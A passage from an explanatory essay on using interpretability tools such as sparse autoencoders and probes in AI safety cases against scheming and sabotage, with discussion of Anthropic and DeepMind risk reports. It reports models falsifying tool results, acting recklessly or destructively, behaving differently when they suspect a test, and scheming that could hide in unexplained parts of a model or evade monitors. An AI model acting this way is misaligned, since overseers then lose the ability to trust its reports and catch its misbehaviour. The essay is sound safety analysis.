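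The explanations available at the time were far less complete. Nanda's best example was a single attention head in GPT-2 Small that mostly stops the model from wrongly repeating earlier words. The explanation recovered 77% of the head's contribution, and a more specific version recovered only 30–40%. In the comments, Rohin Shah said reaching 99% with existing methods means including so much of the model that the explanation is no longer sparse. Shah suspected the models really are this messy. Another commenter, John Wentworth, blamed primitive methods and wanted researchers to keep analysing what remained unexplained until they reached 99%.

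### Converting lost performance into training compute

Greenblatt proposed comparing the loss with a scaling curve, which shows how a model's loss falls as developers spend more compute on training it. The curve gives the amount of compute that would produce a model as good as the explanation. A common form is

$$L(C) = E + K\,C^{-\gamma}$$

where $C$ is the training compute and $K$ and $\gamma$ are fitted numbers. The floor $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, $L - E$, is the reducible loss. An explanation with loss $L_{\text{expl}}$ is as good as a model trained with a share

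$$\rho = \left(\frac{L_{\text{expl}} - E}{L_{\text{model}} - E}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

of the original compute. If $\gamma$ is 0.05, a 10% rise in reducible loss gives $\rho = 1.1^{-20}$, or about 15%. In other words, the explanation loses 85% of the compute.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) predicted an exponent of about 0.054, but its formula has no floor, so the exponent describes the total loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds that nearly all studies get about 0.05 when they leave out the floor. Fits that include a floor give larger exponents. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) quotes 0.155–0.178 for Chinchilla, a set of scaling experiments by DeepMind. With these exponents, a 10% rise in reducible loss corresponds to keeping 54–59%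 of the compute instead of 15%.

That sounds reassuring, but a strong model is already close to the floor, so a small rise in total loss can be a large rise in reducible loss. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refits the Chinchilla data with an exponent of 1/6 and a floor of about 1.76. The table applies both kinds of curve to the strong model from the earlier example, with its loss of 2.0 and a baseline of 7:

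| Loss recovered | Resulting loss | Compute kept (no floor, $\gamma = 0.05$) | Compute kept (floor of 1.76, $\gamma = 1/6$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 98% | 2.1 | 38% | 12% |
| 99% | 2.05 | 61% | 32% |
| 99.9% | 2.005 | 95% | 88% |

The curves differ by a factor of three at 98%, but on both, an explanation that recovers 90% of the loss discards about 99% of the compute. This supports Greenblatt and Shlegeris's main point, but not any exact threshold.

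Even a careful fit leaves a lot of uncertainty. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) uses the same conversion from loss to compute to measure the harm from repeated training data. Loss increases of 2–4% were equivalent to losing roughly 19–33% of the compute. An error of 1% in the reducible loss changes the equivalent compute by about 3% on the fitted curve. The curve had only six data points, so the paper treats the percentages as rough estimates.

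Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues made this conversion for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained an SAE with 16 million features on one layer, about five sixths of the way through the model. When they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss when measured from zero ablation. This passes Greenblatt's 98% threshold, but only because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. In the example above, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.2 recovers 96% from a baseline of 7 but 98.2% from a baseline of 13. A threshold for loss recovered is therefore meaningless unless the developer also states the baseline.

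In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues knew of only one other method with a published figure, the one used on GPT-4. For their own decomposition of a model with 67 million parameters, they found the point in training at which the original model had the same loss as the decomposed one. Removing only the leftover matrix, with every subcomponent at full strength, raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.72, equivalent to keeping 82% of the training compute. With random mixtures of the unimportant subcomponents, the loss was 2.84 and the figure was 27%. The figure was 12%, as already mentioned, for the version a person would want to read, which keeps only the subcomponents that mattered on each input.

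These percentages are not directly comparable with the one for GPT-4, because Bushnaq and colleagues replaced nearly all of a tiny model, while Gao and colleagues replaced one layer of a huge one. Estimating the percentage from a model's own training run also differs from using a scaling curve, because a half-trained model is usually worse than one whose training was planned for the smaller budget.

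Larger models seem harder to explain completely. Gao and colleagues found that larger models within the GPT-4 family needed larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active features. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimated that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might require billions or trillions of features.

### Does the missing performance matter?

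Nanda called the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 compelling, but replied that the gap probably lies in a few crucial things that GPT-4 gets right and GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than in a slight improvement at everything. An explanation might capture those things while doing slightly worse on everything else, and its overall score would then understate its value.

Nanda's reply also shows that a high score can mislead, since this average too can hide rare large effects. In the example, an explanation that recovers 99.9% adds an average of 0.005 to the loss. That entire increase could come from an error of 5 on one token in 1,000. A model might need only a few tokens to decide to sabotage something, so even 99.9% doesn't guarantee that the explanation covers the decision.

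Nanda also suspected that some of the lost performance comes from the disturbance that any ablation causes, rather than from gaps in the explanation. Shlegeris saw no reason to assume this, since the loss would also rise if the explanation were wrong in some important way.

Greenblatt suggested retraining the rest of the model around the explanation to separate the two. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a similar method. Researchers freeze an SAE, insert it into the model, and train small corrections to the model's weights until its outputs are again close to the original ones. This takes 15 million tokens and changes at most 3% of the parameters. If performance recovers, the SAE's features contained enough information to support it.

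However, this doesn't show that the error term was unimportant in the original model. The corrected layers may have learned to compute from the features what they used to read from the error term. The developer could avoid this problem by deploying the corrected model with the SAE left in place, so that information could pass that layer only through the dictionary's features. The developer would have to accept any remaining loss in performance, and would still have to label the features correctly and explain the other layers.

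### Evidence instead of a threshold

Shlegeris thought there was probably no single threshold for enumerative safety. The safety argument depends on how strongly a search that finds nothing supports the hypothesis that the model is safe, and this support changes gradually as researchers explain more of the model.

Suppose the model has a dangerous mechanism. Let $c$ be the probability that it is in the readable part, and $d$ the probability that researchers would recognise it there. The search then succeeds with probability $cd$, which is the $s$ in the earlier formula for a search that finds nothing. If there are no false alarms, a safe model always passes, and a dangerous one passes with probability $1 - cd$. The likelihood ratio in favour of safety is therefore

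$$\frac{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{dangerous})} = \frac{1}{1 - cd}$$

With $c = 0.9$ and $d = 0.95$, the ratio is about 7. Raising $c$ to 0.99 increases it to about 17. If the developer started with a 10% probability that the model was dangerous, the search would lower it to 1.6% in the first case and 0.7% in the second.

| | $d = 0.5$ | $d = 0.95$ | $d = 0.999$ |
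|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 0.5$ | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| $c = 0.9$ | 1.8 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| $c = 0.99$ | 2.0 | 17 | 91 |
| $c = 0.999$ | 2.0 | 20 | 500 |

A more complete explanation helps little if researchers often fail to recognise what they are looking at. Even with a complete explanation, the ratio cannot exceed 2 when $d$ is 0.5, or 20 when $d$ is 0.95. At $d = 0.95$, a developer who has already reached $c = 0.99$ would gain more from better labels than from a better dictionary. A developer might want a ratio in the hundreds before trusting a model that could cause a catastrophe, and that requires both $c$ and $d$ to be above 0.99.

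Greenblatt thought that interpretability was unlikely to provide a ratio above 10 against deceptive alignment (a model that behaves well only to avoid correction), even if the research went well. In the formula, this means $cd$ would probably stay below 0.9. One reason was that the unexplained part could contain the scheming. Another was that a full explanation would probably be a huge program, and people might understand each line without noticing that the lines add up to a scheme. Greenblatt expected it to be much easier to show that a model is deceptive. A successful method could find inputs that make the model try to take over, and a few of these would be convincing however much of the model was still unexplained.

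Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the dialogue, was more hopeful, because scheming might involve many parts of a model. If at least 1% of the circuits differed noticeably from those of an honest model, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Researchers could then leave most of the model unexplained. But they would have to be able to explain every circuit in the sample. The readable part of the model could not serve as a random sample, since dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts. And if scheming involved only one circuit in 100,000, a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss it.

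### Nobody has measured $c$

Variance explained and loss recovered are averages over ordinary text, so they don't estimate $c$, which concerns where a dangerous mechanism would be if the model had one. The two averages also disagree with each other. For the GPT-4 SAE, recovering 98.2% of the loss corresponded to 10% of the compute, and neither number indicates where a plan to deceive would be. Delisle and Tan found that removing the dominant direction before training could make an SAE up to 44% less damaging to the model. They found this in models where the variance explained was already so high that it could hardly improve.

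Nobody has measured $c$ for any deployed model, so the ratios of 7 and 17 only illustrate the arithmetic. Researchers could estimate $c$ by building model organisms with many different dangerous mechanisms and counting how many of the mechanisms act through readable features. If all of them did, about 30 independent organisms would show with 95% confidence that $c$ is above 0.9, and about 300 would show that it is above 0.99. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of mechanisms the researchers built.

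Shlegeris explained why that restriction is serious. Builders limited to simple methods, such as training the model on examples of bad behaviour, may produce mechanisms that are much easier to find than natural ones. If they can use any method, they can design mechanisms specifically to defeat the interpretability tools, including tools that would have caught a natural schemer. Shlegeris therefore saw no way to design a test of the right difficulty. A developer could still run both kinds of test and treat the results as rough upper and lower estimates of $c$, though the range might be too wide to be useful.

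### Can a developer set a threshold for one behaviour?

A developer worried about sabotage may not need to explain how the model writes poetry. Arthur Conmy, another commenter, argued that performance on all text doesn't matter if researchers judge an explanation by how well it accounts for a specific task.

Choosing a task that weak models do badly on also deals with the problem of the crude baseline. Greenblatt's example was APPS, a set of programming problems. GPT-4 solved roughly 50% of the interview-level problems and GPT-3.5 roughly 20%. If GPT-4 still solved 40% after researchers replaced its internals with their explanation, the explanation would cover two thirds of the gap between the models. It would have to include something that GPT-3.5 lacks, even though it covered far less than 99% of the gap.

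But Greenblatt expected 40% on APPS to be hard because many parts of the model contribute, which is also why 98% on web text is hard. Small errors also add up in long tasks. If a program needs 100 correct steps and the explanation gets each one right 99% of the time, the whole program is right only 37% of the time.

Shlegeris proposed a demanding test of this kind. Researchers would take an explanation of how a large model does some task, add it to a small model that is bad at the task, and see whether the small model gets 80% of the way to the large one's performance. Success would be strong evidence that the explanation contains the ability itself. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expected attempts to fail. Nanda was also unsure about multiple-choice questions, because the factual knowledge behind the answers is probably spread over many MLP layers.

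The proposal more relevant to safety is to explain more than 98% of only the safety-relevant parts. Greenblatt doubted that anyone could do this without also understanding many other parts. A feature for "the user will not check this" might take its input from hundreds of features about the user, the task and the conversation, and its effects might depend on how the model plans and writes code. Researchers who leave all of that unexplained can't tell whether the feature's label is accurate.

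Deciding which parts are relevant is also a problem. Researchers would probably start from the features that look dangerous and follow their connections. This could explain one route to sabotage very well but miss a second route that runs through the error term. Even if the explanation covers only part of the model, researchers need to search the rest for other routes, using a test such as the one for circuit completeness.

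A narrow target also makes it easier for a bad explanation to score well. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* describes this problem when a large model is decomposed using only a few examples. If the only example is "Tiger Woods plays golf", the decomposition can learn a few components in the last layer that write "golf" directly, without capturing how the model retrieves the fact. The output matches perfectly, but the model doesn't use that mechanism. The paper reduces the problem by replacing only some of the layers at a time, so that a shortcut has to work alongside the original layers. A dictionary trained in advance on general text can't learn a shortcut for one prompt, though some of its features may still fit a few prompts by chance.

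A completeness threshold for a single behaviour is most useful when the behaviour is common enough to provide thousands of varied test prompts. Refusal is common enough, so a developer could require that readable features reproduce nearly all refusals, and that removing those features stops nearly all of them, on prompts not used to choose the features. Sabotage is too rare for this, and a test on model organisms (models deliberately trained to misbehave) would show only how completely the explanation covers planted sabotage.

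## What do safety cases claim from interpretability today?

Anthropic's published arguments about sabotage rely mainly on how its models behave in tests and in use, although interpretability has played a larger supporting role since 2025. The arguments don't depend on explaining a minimum share of a model.

### Anthropic's risk reports

The 2025 pilot report used almost no interpretability. It focused on Claude Opus 4, about which Anthropic (2025) defended three claims:

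- The model is unreliable at long, complex tasks.
- It can't reliably hide what it is doing during such tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

The evidence came from capability tests, an audit with more than a dozen kinds of behavioural test, the model's written reasoning, and monitoring of its use inside the company. Anthropic wrote that it had not used tools that examine a model's internals "in any significant way", so the error term does not affect this argument.

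Interpretability could have helped with a different weakness. If Opus 4 recognised tests and behaved well only in them, the audit would have been misleading. Anthropic argued that the model was too unreliable to keep this up across hundreds of simulated scenarios without revealing it. That argument gets weaker as models improve, and Anthropic expects interpretability to provide firmer evidence against this kind of deception.

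*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), by the report's first author, describes how the argument came to have this form. The team had planned three independent arguments: that the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, that it didn't intend to, and that the company would catch it if it tried. None held up well enough. Without monitoring, current models could already do "quite scary things". Bowman was fairly convinced that they had no hidden malign intentions, but couldn't rule out that some rare context would make a model depart from its normal character. No leading developer had all the infrastructure for a compelling argument that it would catch sabotage.

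The team instead listed nine ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, defended a few dozen small claims, and argued from them that each of the nine was unlikely. This took about six months and required information from hundreds of people. They called the result a risk report because "safety case" suggests a rigour that other industries base on decades of failure statistics. Bowman also said the exercise showed where an interpretability method the team had not prioritised could greatly strengthen part of the argument. Small claims suit interpretability because partial evidence can support one of them without ruling out every kind of bad intention.

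Interpretability has a more definite role in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. One of the report's main claims is that an alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous coherent goals, meaning goals the model would pursue consistently across many situations. Interpretability is one of four sources of evidence for this claim, alongside simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use and external testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* from February 2026 follows the same structure.

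Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of Opus 4.6. Anthropic considers it likely, though not certain, that this would have caught misaligned goals that were active in many contexts. It does not expect the investigation to have caught misalignment that appears only in contexts the researchers didn't study. Both judgments concern $s$, the chance that a search finds a problem that exists. If "likely" means 80%, finding nothing lowers a 10% probability of broadly active misaligned goals to about 2%. If $s$ is 20% for misalignment in narrow contexts, finding nothing lowers a 10% probability only to about 8%.

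Anthropic's discussion of the investigation gives no such percentages and doesn't mention reconstruction error. It gives better figures for its behavioural methods. In one exercise, an automated auditor working without human help identified the problem in 7 of 10 older models that researchers had prompted to behave oddly. A success rate for the interpretability work would make the word "likely" much easier to assess.

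The argument for Opus 4.6 would mostly hold without the investigation. Anthropic treats four things as essential for most of the risks: its expectations from earlier models and training, the alignment findings, the limits of the model's abilities, and the company's safeguards. Interpretability supports the alignment findings, and limited interpretability work on models like Claude Opus 4.5 gives some reassurance about the expectations, but the findings and expectations both rest mainly on other evidence. Anthropic also says it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive verdict by studying a model in isolation.

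Interpretability methods found more in later models. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer about two thirds of the way through that model and used gradients to find the features with the largest effects. These included features labeled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4a*, from the same set of summaries, reports that features for concealment and rule violation were often active while the model did something forbidden, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of this.

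Such findings are valuable, but finding nothing with a dictionary for one layer is weak evidence that a problem is absent. The dictionary doesn't cover the other layers, and gradients can miss a mechanism that is below its threshold on the test prompt. *Section 4a* describes a 24-hour round of alignment tests, with about 12 lines of investigation, that took place before Anthropic made the model available in its internal agent tools. The tests found no coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only later.

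Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview bases its argument on how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt is to succeed. It cites past interpretability work as additional reassurance that earlier models were not hiding their goals. By September 2026, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. So far, models' behaviour seems to have influenced the overall risk assessment more than interpretability findings have.

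### Does the model think it is in a test?

The published arguments rely most on interpretability when a model might be behaving well because it suspects a test. Anthropic ran most of its essential evaluations of Opus 4.6 both normally and with steering vectors meant to suppress this suspicion. Anthropic found that such steering made Mythos Preview somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, but had only limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

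The error term matters less here if the steering vector comes from whole activations. Suppose researchers find a direction $v$, of length 1, that separates activations in obvious tests from activations in real use, and remove it:

$$a' = a - (v \cdot a)\,v$$

Since $a = \hat a + e$, this removes the component along $v$ from both the reconstruction and the error term. Turning down an SAE feature would leave the error term unchanged. But if the model also represents its suspicion along another direction, neither kind of steering removes that representation.

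The small effect on deception may therefore mean that the model behaves honestly whether or not it suspects a test, or that the steering left enough suspicion in place to keep it honest. The change in misuse shows that the steering did something, but a random disturbance might also weaken a model's refusals. Researchers could check for this by steering with random vectors of the same size. They could also test whether the steering removes enough suspicion by applying it to a model organism trained to lie only outside tests. If the organism still doesn't lie, then finding that steering doesn't change another model's honesty is only weak evidence that the other model would be honest outside tests.

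Without steering, Anthropic would have to rely more on data from real use. A model's ability to recognise tests can't distort those data, but they include few strange or extreme situations. Losing the steering results would therefore most weaken the safety argument's claims about behaviour that appears only in such situations.

The problem has grown with the newest models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation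 awareness* that the system card gives little or no indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

A model's awareness of being tested can weaken the evidence from an audit. Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds no deception. Taken at face value, this shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. If the model suspects a test in 43% of the transcripts and always behaves honestly when it does, only the other 570 count, and the limit rises to about 0.5%. Even that limit is optimistic, because the excluded scenarios, which look most like tests, are probably the ones with the highest stakes. The 43% is also uncertain, since the tools may miss awareness in parts of the model they can't read, and the judge may report connections that aren't there.

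### Google DeepMind's case under outside review

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro argues that a scheming model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. The evidence comes from behavioural tests on proxy tasks, so the argument doesn't need a dictionary, but it assumes that the model didn't fail those tests on purpose.

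*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of this argument by six outsiders, who worked on it for about a day a week over three months using the Assurance 2.0 method. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for setting out its structure and some of its possible defeaters unusually clearly. But they could not tell what counted as "severe harm", whether the "model" included its tools and memory, or which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use it. It was also unclear whether the case played any part in the decision to deploy.

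The reviewers' most damaging objection is to DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, from which DeepMind inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. They gave two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. These cases show that one accepted change can cause severe harm, and that ordinary controls can fail without anyone being especially stealthy. Because both were accidents, they don't show how easily a schemer could get a harmful change past review.

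DeepMind's case also named doubts without showing how much they mattered. The reviewers counted unresolved defeaters among its faults, and DeepMind had published no quantitative analysis of possible remaining failures. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model can't tell from a list of doubts whether they raise the risk by a tenth or tenfold. A developer who mentions the error term only as a limitation makes the same mistake.

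Doubts are hard to quantify, though. Two of the reviewers tried to estimate how much more probable the test results would be if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. The likelihood ratio $1/(1 - cd)$ expresses the same comparison for a search that finds nothing. The reviewers found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but the results were not directly useful. Developers will probably have similar trouble estimating $c$ and $d$.

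### Objections from safety engineering

Safety engineering specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a broader criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, saying that AI safety cases are typically written after a model has been built, to justify releasing it. In other industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. Aircraft, for example, are safe because engineers reduced the dangers at every stage, not just because the aircraft passed test flights. A safety case written at the end to confirm a decision risks becoming what the field calls "paper safety".

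For an argument based on a dictionary, this would mean recording, from the start of training, whether training ever rewarded the model for keeping monitored features inactive, which version of the model the dictionary came from, and how much the error term changed afterwards. A developer who looks at the error term only before release can't reconstruct all of this.

The comparison with aircraft has limits, because engineers know far more about which designs make an engine safe than anyone knows about which training makes a model honest. Anthropic has moved some way towards this approach. Its reports on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview include evidence about training incentives. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error let the reward depend on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. That could have taught the model to hide that reasoning, and tests of the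 finished model might not have revealed the cause.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that decision-makers may approve safety cases they don't understand, especially when they are in a hurry and AI has written some of the documents. They propose that each decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement, in which they claim to understand enough to make the decision. Decision-makers support this claim by showing they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. The statement includes a "residual-incomprehension register", a list of what the person doesn't understand and whether it matters.

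The error term would clearly belong in such a register. Barrett and colleagues also ask developers to identify simplifications that are false but "true enough" for the decision. Treating a reconstruction as if it were the activation is one such simplification, and the measured effect of the error term is evidence about whether it is true enough. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but did not run them, so it is not yet known whether the method would improve real decisions.

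### Narrower claims

An incomplete explanation can still support a useful claim if the claim is narrow enough. The easiest claim to defend is that researchers found a specific problem. For example, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it recognised these actions as wrong while taking them. Such a claim can be true however large the error term is. The main reason to doubt it is that researchers may have misread a feature. A feature labelled "concealment", for instance, might respond to code for hiding a file rather than to an intention to hide something. Researchers can check whether the feature is also active in innocent sessions with similar code, and whether suppressing it changes the behaviour.

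A developer might also claim that a named mechanism accounts for a stated share of one behaviour on a stated set of prompts. The main defeater is a second mechanism, possibly in the error term, that can produce the same behaviour. The phrase "accounts for" can hide this possibility. In the small story-writing model described earlier, three neurons reproduced almost all of a prediction, but most of the prediction survived without them. A more precise claim would be: "On 5,000 new harmful requests from this source, zeroing these 40 features while leaving the error terms in place stops at least 80% of refusals." Any refusals that a second mechanism still produces would then count against the 80%, at least on those requests.

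To avoid depending on a dictionary's coverage, a developer can claim that a probe saw no sign of the behaviour. A probe is a small classifier trained on whole activations. If it computes a weighted sum with weights $w$, then

$$w \cdot a = w \cdot \hat a + w \cdot e$$

so its score automatically includes whatever the error term contributes in that direction. The claim should state how many known cases the probe catches and how often it gives a false alarm. Its main defeater is that real misbehaviour may differ from the examples used in training and leave its signal in a direction that the probe ignores. The probe also covers only the layers and token positions that it reads.

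### A worked claim

Suppose a company uses an AI agent for coding and wants to limit false reports about tools, such as saying that a test passed when it failed. This is a realistic worry, since Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes falsified the results of tools that failed. Checking every report against the tool's log would take too long, so the company monitors a set of dictionary features, $H$, and checks only the sessions that trigger an alarm. It wants to claim:

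*Over the next 30 days, at most 1 in 500 internal coding sessions will contain a false report that the monitor misses.*

The company keeps the model, the dictionary and the tools fixed for those 30 days, and lets new kinds of work make up no more than 5% of sessions. The rest of the argument might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Claim | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of familiar sessions contain a false report | Staff check 3,000 random sessions against tool logs and find 15 | Behaviour |
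| The monitor misses at most 10% of these reports | It misses 20 of 400 false reports that staff found through the logs | Behaviour and features |
| At most 10% of sessions with new kinds of work contain a false report | Staff find 15 in 300 trial sessions | Behaviour |
| **Error term:** in new kinds of work, at most 20% of false reports can occur without $H$ | After researchers zero $H$ and leave the error terms in place, 9 of 100 false reports remain | Interpretability |

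Each limit holds with 99% confidence if the sessions are independent and representative, so all four hold together with at least 96% confidence. They add up to

$$\underbrace{1\% \times 10\%}_{\text{familiar work}} + \underbrace{5\% \times 10\% \times 20\%}_{\text{new work}} = 0.2\%$$

which is 1 in 500.

The company needs no separate allowance for the error term on familiar work. Staff find the 400 false reports without using the monitor, so the 20 misses already include any caused by the signal being in the error term. For new kinds of work, the company has too little experience to measure the miss rate directly, so it must argue that the mechanism stays the same.

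To test this, researchers collect 100 false reports from several kinds of task that they set aside when choosing the features in $H$. They replay each session up to the point where the model writes its report, so they don't have to simulate tools. Then they zero the features in $H$ at every token, leave all the error terms in place, and let the model write the report again. If the false report disappears, at least one feature in $H$ must have been active, because zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing. The alarm would have caught that session if its threshold was low enough. The researchers also check that the altered model can still write accurate reports, in case the ablation has broken it.

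If a false report remains, it came through the error term or through features that nobody monitors. The researchers can tell which by repeating the test with error terms from honest sessions. If the false report disappears, it probably came through the error term, and the company needs a better dictionary or a probe that reads the whole activation. If the false report remains, adding features to $H$ might be enough.

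The test covers only error values that occurred in those 100 sessions. An adversarial search for more harmful values would make the limit more credible but could not prove it. If the company can't support the error-term claim at all, it must assume the monitor misses every false report in new kinds of work. The total then rises to 0.6%, or about 1 in 170 sessions. The company could still make that weaker claim using only the other three lines.

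Interpretability can't supply the two frequencies in the argument, because even a perfect account of how the model produces a false report doesn't show how often the situations that trigger it will arise. The frequencies have to be measured from the model's behaviour, which would make the same approach much harder to apply to concealed sabotage. No tool log would identify the 400 known cases, and if the company used model organisms instead, it would be measuring miss rates for those organisms rather than for the model in the safety case.

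## Should safety arguments rely on dictionary methods at all?

The company in that example could have used a probe instead of a dictionary. A probe trained on known false reports takes the whole activation as input, including the error term, and nobody has to label any features. If probes detect known dangers at least as well as features do, a developer needs some other reason to base a safety argument on a dictionary.

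### Features against plain probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared features with probes on the realistic task of recognising prompts from users seeking help with something harmful. A prompt still counted as harmful if it came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's refusals. The training set had 4,046 prompts, with four jailbreaks. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with two new jailbreaks. Both sets contained harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful question.

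Smith and colleagues found that a linear probe did better on new jailbreaks than detectors built from dictionary features. They had expected the reverse, because a detector limited to a few meaningful features should have less chance to learn accidental patterns. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe, on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single feature could separate harmful from harmless prompts even in the training data. Detectors with about 20 features were almost perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

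Another of their experiments bears directly on the error term. They trained linear probes on the reconstruction $\hat a$ instead of the activation $a$. Such a probe can use all the features at once and doesn't need their labels, so any drop in its score comes from the reconstruction:

| Dictionary | AUROC lost on familiar kinds of prompt | AUROC lost on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
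| Trained further on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On unfamiliar prompts, the probe that read the original dictionary's reconstructions misranked about one pair in 20, compared with about one in 1,000 for the probe that read whole activations. The loss was 27 times as large as on familiar prompts. A developer who tested only familiar jailbreaks would have concluded that the error term hardly mattered.

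Smith and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction loses relevant information. The information may also have survived, with the new probe having learned a direction that transfers badly. Researchers could check this by using the ordinary probe's weights $w$ to compute $w \cdot \hat a$ and $w \cdot e$ separately on the unfamiliar prompts. If $w \cdot \hat a$ alone still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, the reconstruction would have kept the signal.

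The comparison was slightly unfair to dictionaries. While inspecting their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two classes. They removed this and other formatting differences, which the linear probe would otherwise probably have learned. In hindsight, they also doubted that even a perfect dictionary should beat a probe, because harmful intent might be a mixture of many of the model's concepts, and an accidental pattern might have as clean a feature as the real signal. Still, they cite a similar result from Apollo Research, where linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. Smith's team cut back its work on improving SAEs but kept them as a tool.

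### Results on 113 datasets

Harmful intent in particular could be a concept that features capture poorly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) therefore tested a wide range of concepts. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes 113 datasets, including one for predicting whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page.

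For each dataset, the researchers picked the best of five ordinary methods on validation data and recorded its test score. They then added detectors built from 16 or 128 dictionary features to the candidates and repeated the selection. Any improvement in the test score is what a researcher would gain from having a dictionary. To test conditions where features might help more, they made the tasks harder by using as few as two examples, flipping up to half of the labels, unbalancing the classes, or changing the kind of test data. Features gave no consistent gain in any of these conditions.

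Some early successes disappeared when the baselines improved. Detectors that pooled SAE features over all the tokens in a text beat a baseline that read only the last token on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% for detectors that used features at the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% when the baseline also used every token. Newer SAE designs, which reconstruct activations more accurately, did not produce significantly better detectors, so shrinking the error term may do little to improve a monitor.

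A commenter pointed out that an ideal dictionary, with no error and a clear meaning for every feature, might also do worse in this comparison. Some of the tasks may depend on many features at once, and Kantamneni and colleagues used the same layer for every task, even though the model may represent some concepts in other layers. These are good reasons not to treat the results as a measure of how accurately dictionaries describe the model. This objection matters less for a monitor, because the developer needs to detect sabotage whether or not the model has a single feature for it.

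### Would a random dictionary do as well?

A dictionary can score well on common measures of quality even if it has learned few of the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other designs almost none.

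Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so for Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with handicapped ones. One handicap forced each feature's direction to stay close to a random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The scores were nearly the same:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | SAE with directions near a random start |
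|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

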